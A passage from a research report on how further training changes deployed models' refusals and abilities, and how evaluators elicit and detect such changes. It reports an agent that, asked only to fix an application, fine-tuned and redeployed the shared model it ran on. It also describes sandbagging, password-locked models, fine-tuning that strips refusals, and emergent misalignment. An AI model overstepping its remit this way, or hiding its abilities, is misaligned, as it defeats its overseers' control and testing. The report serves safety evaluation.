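Guo and colleagues' remedy protects the weight changes that matter most to refusals. The software first uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in which changing the LoRA weights would most affect the model's safe answers. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the effect. During later training, it takes each proposed update *g* and removes the part that lies along those directions:

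safer update = *g* − *VV*ᵀ*g*

where the columns of *V* are the protected directions. If an update would change two weights by 3 and 4, and only the first is protected, the software leaves the first alone and changes the second by 4. The full method relaxes this rule in layers that matter less to safety and penalises changes to the model's answers on the safety examples. It also tests the model after each subject and briefly retrains it on the safety examples if its score has fallen by more than 5%.

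Bach and colleagues' method needs no safety examples. It measures each training example's gradient, which shows how strongly the example would change the weights. The examples with the largest gradients damaged safety the most, even though their content was harmless, and moved the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. The method trains only on the fifth of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median in size. Selecting examples at random barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, which still complied with 31.1% of harmful requests, so the benefit didn't come just from training on less data. The method requires 51% more computation.

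| Study and model | Stages | Measure | Before | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 3 | Safety score (higher is safer) | 91.4 | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 5 | Safety score | 91.4 | 24.9 | 81.6 |
| Guo and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 3 | Safety score | 88.7 | 39.2 | 82.6 |
| Bach and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | Harmful requests complied with (lower is safer) | 2.1% | 36.7% | 10.2% |
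| Bach and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | Harmful requests complied with | 3.2% | 44.2% | 18.3% |
| Bach and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 4 | Harmful requests complied with | – | 16.6% | 6.0% |

Bach and colleagues' figures after training are averages over the four stages, and the rates varied widely between stages. Neither remedy did much harm to the skills being taught. Guo and colleagues' Llama model averaged 61.4 on medicine, law and code with the remedy and 62.7 without it.

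Methods designed to prevent ordinary forgetting are less dependable at preserving safety behaviours. One such method, O-LoRA, keeps the weight changes for each new task in separate directions. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's compliance from 36.7% to 16.5% in Bach and colleagues' tests, but raised Llama-2-7B's safety score only from 43.6 to 48.7 in Guo and colleagues'. Mixing 10% safety examples into each stage's data raised the Llama score to 64.8, which still recovered less than half of the loss.

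None of these methods guarantees anything about the next update, but *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does. The method computes a region around the current weights and proves that every model inside it meets a chosen standard on a set of test data. In the simplest version, the region is a box that sets a range for each weight. If the range allows a weight to move by 0.01 and an update would move it by 0.03, the software cuts the change to 0.01. The guarantee then holds whatever the new training data contains.

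However, a small box leaves little room to learn, and finding the largest possible one is computationally infeasible, so the method approximates it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on tasks such as image recognition and hate-speech classification. Proving that a classifier keeps its accuracy also falls far short of proving that a chatbot will refuse every dangerous request, because the method requires a standard that evaluators can score on sample data.

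### Models that train on their own tasks

Refusals can also weaken when no person chooses the training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that generate their own practice tasks. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a single model writes coding problems and then learns by solving them. Every Absolute-Zero model they tested, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, was less safe after this training. So was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained on planning tasks from another system, AgentGen. They also ran Absolute-Zero's training themselves for 200 steps, testing two models every ten steps, and found that safety tended to decline throughout. Safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

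Some of the Absolute-Zero models started as base models, which haven't had the usual training in refusing requests, so their results don't show how well refusal training lasts. SEAgent, a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer and practises on its own failures, is a clearer case. After this practice, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

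A short round of safety training restored little of the lost safety. In one 7-billion-parameter Absolute-Zero model, it raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the model's original level.

The largest drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues report came from a change to the model's prompt, not from training. A 480-billion-parameter coding model refused 99.4% of requests for risky code at first, but only 54.4% when its prompt included strategies it had saved from earlier work. Deleting those strategies should restore its refusals.

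Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Shao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code also became misaligned in other areas. The training data may not even need to be harmful. *What happens when a model thinks it is AGI*, a post on LessWrong, describes models fine-tuned to claim that they were artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The post reports more harmful actions from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 than from control versions in simulated scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and murder, but no such effect in Qwen3-30B. The controls were not quite a neutral baseline, so this is weak evidence. Still, a developer who tests a model only on the subject of its new training data could miss such changes.

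### A coding agent that replaced its own model

In the cases so far, a person decided to train the model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an agent that made that decision itself. In Irregular's setup, the same open-weights model powered both an application that translated plain English into an invented query language and the coding agent that maintained the application.

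The application got none of its test queries right at first. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions didn't mention training or replacing the model. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version. This replaced the model used by the application and all future copies of the agent.

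Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Fine-tuning is a reasonable response to this fault, since the model could hardly have known an invented language. But the agents in effect treated permission to repair an application as permission to change a model that other services used.

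Irregular also showed that such an update could remove a learned refusal, and that the model could absorb sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the source. Both changes affected every service and agent that ran on the shared model. Someone who tested only the repaired application would see that it now answered its queries, but could easily miss the lost refusal. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model, and separately evaluating and approving any modified model.

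### More help from the same ability

As in the CodeBot example, a model can give more help with a harmful task just by refusing less:

chance of useful help = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate when it tries

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task 60% of the time when it tries, but refuses 95% of requests. A user who asks once has a 3% chance of getting useful help. If further training on ordinary data lowers the refusal rate to 50%, the chance rises to 30%, though the model has learned nothing about the task. Even if forgetting also cuts the success rate to 54%, the chance is still 27%, nine times the original 3%.

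Guo and colleagues found roughly this pattern. After three stages of ordinary training, Llama-2-7B's safety score had fallen by more than half, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped only from 46.1 to 44.8. Its average score on medicine, law and code rose from 38.2 to 62.7. In a subject where the new skill could be misused, both parts of the formula could therefore rise together.

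When further training weakens a model's refusals, it makes the most difference to people who ask once and give up, because people who keep asking could sometimes get past the original model's refusals anyway. If each request independently has a 5% chance of getting through, someone who asks the original model ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one attempt at an answer. If a developer judged the model safe because it couldn't do a dangerous task even when it didn't refuse, that judgement still holds after refusals weaken, provided the new training hasn't taught it the task. But a developer who relied on the refusals has to test them again.

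## How do evaluators use training to find what a model could do before release?

An evaluator who only prompts a model can miss abilities that a little training would bring out. Some evaluators therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on the kind of task that worries them, then test the copy. When researchers hid an ability in a model, training on a single good example often brought most of it back. Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of what a model could become than prompting does, but the estimate can still be too low if the deployed model later trains on more or better data than the evaluator had.

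### Why a prompt can miss an ability

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or training to bring out a model's full ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers well with the particular prompt the evaluator uses, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers. A reasonable prompt might ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would. Pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt wouldn't be reasonable, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

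Nobody can try every prompt, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a study in which some models gave worse answers to people who described themselves as uneducated. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that on certain agent tasks the elicitation method changed results much more than the model version did. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute have described the same problem. A model might also deliberately perform below its real ability, which is called sandbagging.

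### A fine-tuning test, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model could repair programs in a rare programming language. The evaluator collects 500 broken programs, with tests that check whether a repair works. The evaluator trains the model on 300 of them, uses another 100 to check when further training stops helping, and keeps the remaining 100 for the final score. If the final score included programs from the training set, the model could score well by memorising repairs.

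As with test-time training, the fair baseline is the frozen model with the best prompt and tools the evaluator can find. The table uses invented results to show how many of the final 100 programs each of two models repaired.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, simple prompt | 12 | 12 |
| Frozen, best prompt and tools | 25 | 25 |
| Frozen, best prompt and tools, at least one success in 50 attempts | 52 | 28 |
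| Trained on 10 programs | 41 | 26 |
| Trained on 300 programs | 45 | 45 |

Training raised both models' scores by 20 points. Model A could probably repair most of these programs already, since it sometimes did so with frozen weights and needed only ten examples to do it regularly. Model B seems to have learned a new skill, because its score rose only with much more data. A developer deciding whether to release either model has the same final score to worry about, but Model A could start repairing programs regularly after a few stray examples in its live training data, while Model B would need a steady supply.

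### Abilities hidden behind a password

To test whether fine-tuning finds hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide some. The models learned to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding version, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model without the password wrote programs about as badly as Pythia-1B, a small model from 2023. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

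Training on good demonstrations usually recovered the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. The multiple-choice questions of MMLU took a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise. Unlocking one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject outside the locked set was much less effective.

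Training sometimes recovered only part of the hidden skill. Models that learned to explain bugs in programs stayed well below their hidden level when they trained on reference explanations, which they probably couldn't imitate closely. They came very close to that level when the explanations came from the model whose skill they were hiding. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised scores above Llama's own but often left them far below the hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this last result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

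They also tried RL, for cases where an evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't write one. Their most successful method ran for 50 rounds, and in each round the model wrote 640 solutions and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining faults, but only if the locked model started out good enough. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and rarely found a right answer to learn from.

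An ability hidden by one of these locks may be easier to recover than one that a model hides for some other reason. Before adding the locks, Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of the models to do each task well, which probably made the ability easier to recover. In a toy task, small models that learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned it through fine-tuning.

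*The Elicitation Game* (2025) gave elicitation methods a harder test by using "circuit-broken" models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that researchers make one by taking a password-locked model and training both its internal activity and its answers to differ when the password is missing. If even RL fails to bring out an ability, the safety case is stronger, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes, though a model that recognises the test might resist the training.

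### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the most detailed public test of this kind in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. A developer can't withdraw published weights or stop people from fine-tuning them, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

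OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering general ability. For biology, the model then trained on expert material and practised searching the web. For cybersecurity, it trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

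The table compares the fine-tuned model with other open-weight models of the time and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level.

| Test | Human expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological risks | About 20% | Lower | About the same |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
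| Faults in published lab protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Faults in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | – | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | – | 3 points lower | Not compared |

The long written answers show how misleading a test of the released model can be. The released model refused every question and scored zero, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. On the other three tests with an expert score, the fine-tuned version scored below the experts.

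The one-point lead over o3 means little, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss, puts o3 ahead on the same test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 points.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from web search. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused the test questions. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. Fine-tuning may have raised the professional score slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five longer exercises on simulated networks unaided. Most failures were general, such as using time poorly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and OpenAI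 had already trained gpt-oss extensively in that kind of agent work.

Other elicitation methods, including fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four points. Repeated attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

OpenAI concluded that even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss didn't reach the company's High capability level in either field. METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent.

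Wallace and colleagues say the true worst case might be higher because their training sets were small, their agent software was basic, and they didn't restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They suspect that restoring it wouldn't give quick gains, because o4-mini, which had more biology in its training data, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology questions after the same anti-refusal training. For specialised biology models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning may bring back abilities that filtering was supposed to keep out.

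OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models it was compared with, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. This supports the decision to release it. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level of capability.

The test also covered only one model, from 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity "with the right tools and access", as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts it. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) called worst-case fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release. But no developer appears to have published an equally detailed fine-tuning study of a newer frontier model.

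### Measuring a gain in computing power

A gain of five points on one test may be much harder to achieve than five points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare improvements by asking how much extra pretraining would have produced the same score. They call this the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = *C*′ / *C*

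*C* is the computing power used to pretrain the model. *C*′ is the amount that would have produced the improved score without the improvement.

One of their examples uses two sizes of GPT-3, from 2020, on school word problems. The smaller model wrote 100 answers to each problem, and a copy of it fine-tuned to judge answers picked the best. Together they outscored the larger model, which wrote one answer per problem. Both sizes had trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their parameter counts, 175 billion and about 6.7 billion, a ratio of about 26. The larger model still scored lower, so the CEG was more than 26. Training the judge used about 0.05% as much computing as pretraining, but answering each problem then took about 200 times as much computing.

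When no two models can be compared this directly, Davidson and colleagues estimate the CEG from a trend. In one case, 200 times as much pretraining raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and better feedback for the judge raised it by 8. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computing power, the feedback raised the score as much as 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the pretraining would have.

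| Improvement | CEG | Training cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | About 13 on general questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked programs | Over 22 on coding puzzles | 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search and other tools | From 1 (no gain) to over 20, depending on the task | 0.1% | Unchanged |

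These rough figures come from other people's experiments, and those researchers may have chosen tests that suited their methods. The CEG becomes meaningless when extra pretraining barely helps. If ten times as much pretraining adds half a point and an improvement adds five points, the formula gives a CEG of 10 billion. A high CEG on one task doesn't mean the model improved overall, whereas more pretraining usually helps across many tasks.

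Some training methods help large models much more than small ones, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lets the CEG vary with the amount of computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses the CEG to separate advances that work at any scale from those that help only with a lot of computing. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after pretraining amount to a factor of 3 a year, though nearly all the methods studied date from 2022 and 2023. No public study appears to have measured the CEG of weight updates based on live use.

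If progress is worth tripling the pretraining each year, three months of it would be worth only about 1.3 times the pretraining. That average is a poor guide to any one dangerous task, because a single cheap improvement can be worth more than 20 times the pretraining on a task it suits. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that people with few resources can make such improvements.

### What developers test, and what margins they leave

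Outsiders cannot easily tell how often developers fine-tune their closed models before release. OpenAI's model card mentions a version of ChatGPT agent trained not to refuse, and earlier tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 in an early example of elicitation by training. However, Anthropic (2025) said in its report on sabotage risk that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities.

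Tests also become uninformative once models score near the maximum. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to decide whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. The review mentions a three-month horizon with "modest scaffolding or tooling improvements", which allows for some improvement in the software around the model but not for months of further training.

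In a separate review of the same model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Evaluators don't have such evidence before release. If a model's weights keep changing, a month without major incidents is also weaker evidence about the version people will use next.

Developers rarely seem to let outside evaluators train their frontier models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and confidential information about them, but the report's summary doesn't list fine-tuning access.

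Some developers leave a margin by acting before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded on 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. Google DeepMind (2025) uses early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In 2024 it aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. That schedule comes closest to allowing for later training, but it assumes that fine-tuning methods improve gradually.

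Other commitments are vaguer. A safety framework reproduced by METR (2025) requires "appropriate safety margins", but its summary does not specify their size. Anthropic's newer policy requires a risk report every three to six months in addition to tests at each release, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That may be frequent enough for a model with fixed weights, but a model updated every five hours, as Cursor's can be, could go through several hundred versions between reports.

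### When the estimate holds, and when it fails

An elicited score is most reliable as a limit when the evaluator removed the model's refusals and later training only makes the model more willing to help. It should also hold fairly well when the later training is RL on the model's own attempts, if the evaluator used a similar reward and trained for at least as long.

It can fail when deployment provides much more data. OpenAI's cybersecurity training used 264 challenges, while Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions for its live training. An evaluator can check for this problem by testing the model at several points during training, as in these invented scores.

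| Training examples | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 46% |

Both models finish at 46%, but Model C has gained eight points from each tenfold increase in data. If that continued, a million examples from users would take it to 62%. Model D has nearly levelled off, so 46% is a better guide to its limit. But that limit applies only to the kind of data the evaluator used. Users may supply examples of skills that the evaluator's training set left out. OpenAI's training set, for example, left out real, previously unknown software flaws.

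A model's gains from later training also depend on how that training divides its computing budget among tasks. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, but trained the model on a whole field. TTT-Discover spent only about $500, all on one problem, and beat the best human-written kernel. A test that spreads its training over hundreds of tasks can therefore underestimate what the same model could do if trained on just one of them.

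A better training signal may matter more than data or computing power. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, when a model almost never succeeded at math, it was hard to recover the ability with RL but easy with a few good demonstrations. An evaluator who can only check the model's answers may therefore see no progress and conclude that the ability is missing. Users could later provide the demonstrations without meaning to, as Tencent's programmers do when they correct a model's code suggestions.

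Developers could reduce these gaps by letting evaluators train a copy of the model on a sample of real user data before live updates begin. No public study appears to have compared a model's elicited score before release with the ability it gained from months of training on live use, so nobody knows how large a margin would be enough.

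## How can one tell that a deployed model's abilities have changed?

Outsiders who can reach a model only over the internet can detect very small changes in it, sometimes for a few dollars a year. Finding out whether the model has become better or worse at anything is much harder. Detecting a rise of two percentage points in a test score takes thousands of questions. A score can also change because the model formats its answers differently, or because the company changed the software around it.

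### What happened to GPT-4 in 2023

In mid-2023, many users thought GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this by comparing the versions OpenAI had saved in March and June. In the study's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

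All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, so GPT-4 had mostly switched from one guess to the other.

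Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would give. The test was easier than it sounds, though, because the composites were a random sample of those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. Calling those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. The March version may not have used this shortcut, but its score is weak evidence that it could do more. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, about 95% of those in the range, so the March version could do well on the revised test and badly on theirs.

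The prompt also asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, and the June version's averaged 4. Without that request, the March version scored 59.6%, so most of its lead came from writing out its working. One can't tell from these scores whether a better prompt would have elicited written working from the June version too.

The programming test shows the difference between behaviour and capability more clearly. GPT-4 wrote solutions to 50 easy problems, and the share that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which the automatic judge couldn't run. Once Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the share of correct solutions rose from 52% to 70%. The same answers therefore show either a 42-point fall or an 18-point rise. Someone whose software broke in June had a real problem,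 but GPT-4 hadn't become worse at programming. (The rise was only nine problems, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better.)

### How outsiders detect a changed model

OpenAI had given the March and June versions different names, but companies often keep the same name when they change a model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek had used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine companies they studied gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering them was the one described in the company's safety report. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) adds that an auditor sees the same name whether a company has replaced a model or only changed how it delivers the model.

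Outsiders can look for a change by asking a model the same simple question many times and comparing the answers with earlier ones. For example, models asked to pick a random number choose some numbers more often than others. Suppose a model chose 7 in 60 of 100 attempts last month and in 35 of 100 today. An unchanged model would produce a difference that large only about once in 2,500 comparisons, so something has probably changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applied the same idea to longer answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five questions 50 times each, with a fixed list of answers for each question. For the four models they studied most closely, over 99.5% of the test's decisions were right. But they tested it on replacements of one whole model with another, which are much easier to detect than a small update.

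Token probabilities reveal smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the software averages several requests and computes

*S* = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability now|

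It then shuffles the "before" and "now" results many times to see how often chance alone gives an *S* that large.

Many services don't reveal token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without them by using "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied. They set the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely token. But if "red" and "blue" are almost tied, tiny rounding differences on the servers decide between them, so both appear when the prompt is repeated. An update that favours "blue" very slightly can make "red" stop appearing.

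In the table, AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher change score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Yearly costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Changes tested | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities (2025) | Fine-tuning, added noise, removed weights | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
| Border inputs (2026) | Fine-tuning, added noise, removed weights | AUC of 0.90 overall, 0.87 for a single fine-tuning step | $2.20 a year |
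| Repeated simple questions (2026) | Replacement of the whole model | Over 99.5% of decisions right | Up to 5 cents a check |

The 2025 study also tried repeating a 100-question algebra test, which reached an AUC of 0.878 but would have cost $332 a year.

These methods still miss some changes. Every method in the 2025 study had trouble detecting LoRA updates, because they change the weights so little. In a half-billion-parameter model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of full fine-tuning. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that none of three methods could reliably detect versions of two models with weights stored at 8-bit precision.

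Live monitoring is also less sensitive than one would expect from the AUC. With hourly checks, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about seven false alarms a month. To limit false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues counted only large, sudden jumps from one day to the next when they monitored 189 live services in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes in just over four months, but they could have missed a model that changed a little every day.

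### Why detection reveals neither direction nor size

All these tests measure how much two sets of outputs differ, but not which set is better. For example, a different next token after "x" doesn't show whether the model has become better or worse at chemistry.

The size of the signal is also a poor guide to how much the weights have changed. A border input can switch to a single answer after a tiny update, and a much larger update could give the same reading. Outputs may also change for reasons unrelated to the weights. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored one open model, Kimi K2, on several companies' servers. In November 2025, they detected a change in nearly every check of one company's service, but none in the service run by the model's developer. A month later, their software flagged a change at another company,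 which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

A cheap detector is still useful as an alarm that tells evaluators when to run more expensive tests of ability.

### How many questions a test of ability needs

Suppose a model's true success rate rises from 50% to 52%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level). If each version answers its own random set of *n* independent questions, the evaluator needs

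*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.50 and *p*₂ = 0.52, that is 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 questions for each version.

Giving both versions of the model the same questions usually helps, because differences in question difficulty cancel out. If 7% of questions go from wrong to right and 5% go from right to wrong, about 2,350 questions are enough to detect the two-point gain. But rewording a question doesn't create a new independent one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each of 30 questions in six ways and treated the result as 30 independent questions, not 180.

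Many real tests are much smaller. Suppose a developer compares each new version with the previous one, using 500 fresh questions for each. A 2-point rise then has only about a 9% chance of showing up as statistically significant. If ten such rises take the model from 50% to 70%, the developer will miss all ten more than a third of the time. But comparing the last version with the first, again using 500 questions for each, would almost certainly reveal the 20-point difference.

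Developers should compare each version with both its immediate predecessor and the version that evaluators originally tested. Outsiders often can't make the second comparison, because the company may no longer offer the original version. They also lack the traffic that lets a company such as Cursor look for changes of 2% to 10% in its users' behaviour.

Evaluators also need to know how much a score varies when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same model. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check with an opinion survey. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, but repeating the survey on a single version changed only 2.8% or 7.0% of them, depending on the version. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the 27%.

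### Other reasons a score can move

A statistically significant change in a score may still come from something other than the weights, such as a rewritten system prompt, a new search tool or a changed safety filter. OpenAI found that changing two settings in the software around GPT-5.6 Sol could triple the model's score while its weights stayed the same.

Routing can also change a product's test score when the models stay the same. Some products send easy requests to a cheaper model and hard ones to a stronger model. If the strong model solves 80% of a test's problems and the cheaper one solves 50%, raising the share of problems sent to the strong model from 20% to 40% raises the score from 56% to 62%. Bugs in the systems that serve a model can also make it seem less capable. In 2025, such bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At the worst point, they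 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Even a large change in behaviour can be hard to explain. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares how ChatGPT-5 replied in August and October 2025 to simulated users, some of whom showed signs of delusion. In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging delusions outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, another AI model graded the replies, and a different team had run the August test. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two tests, so differences in method probably don't fully explain the change in ChatGPT-5. But the results don't show whether OpenAI had changed the weights or something else.

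The inference budget, the amount of computing a model may use on each answer, can raise a test score or hide a change in the model. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew. The change was in what the model tended to do, rather than what it could do, but tests of ability have a similar problem, so evaluators should keep the budget fixed and report it.

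As Barez warned, a continually trained model may also learn the evaluator's questions. Suppose a model's score rises from 60% to 72% on questions it has seen, but it scores only 63% on new ones. If the original checkpoint also scores 60% on the new questions, the two sets are equally hard, and the real gain is probably about 3 points. The other 9 probably come from having seen the questions. Without the original checkpoint, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the new questions are harder.

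### Which measurements are public

Leshin and colleagues publish Stability Arena, a live record that compares models' outputs every few hours. It shows when a service changed, but not whether the model improved.

Public tests of ability are rarer, and they don't isolate the effect of weight updates. MarginLab tests Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on software problems every day. But it always uses the latest version of the agent and the best available model, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, so a change in score can come from new software, a new model or both. A tracker that ran 50 problems a day would have a daily margin of error of about 14 points. DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Cursor hasn't published a series of ability tests on its live checkpoints.

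None of these series covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The closest thing in the 2023 study was a set of 100 sensitive questions, of which GPT-4 directly answered 21% in March and 5% in June. These figures measure its willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

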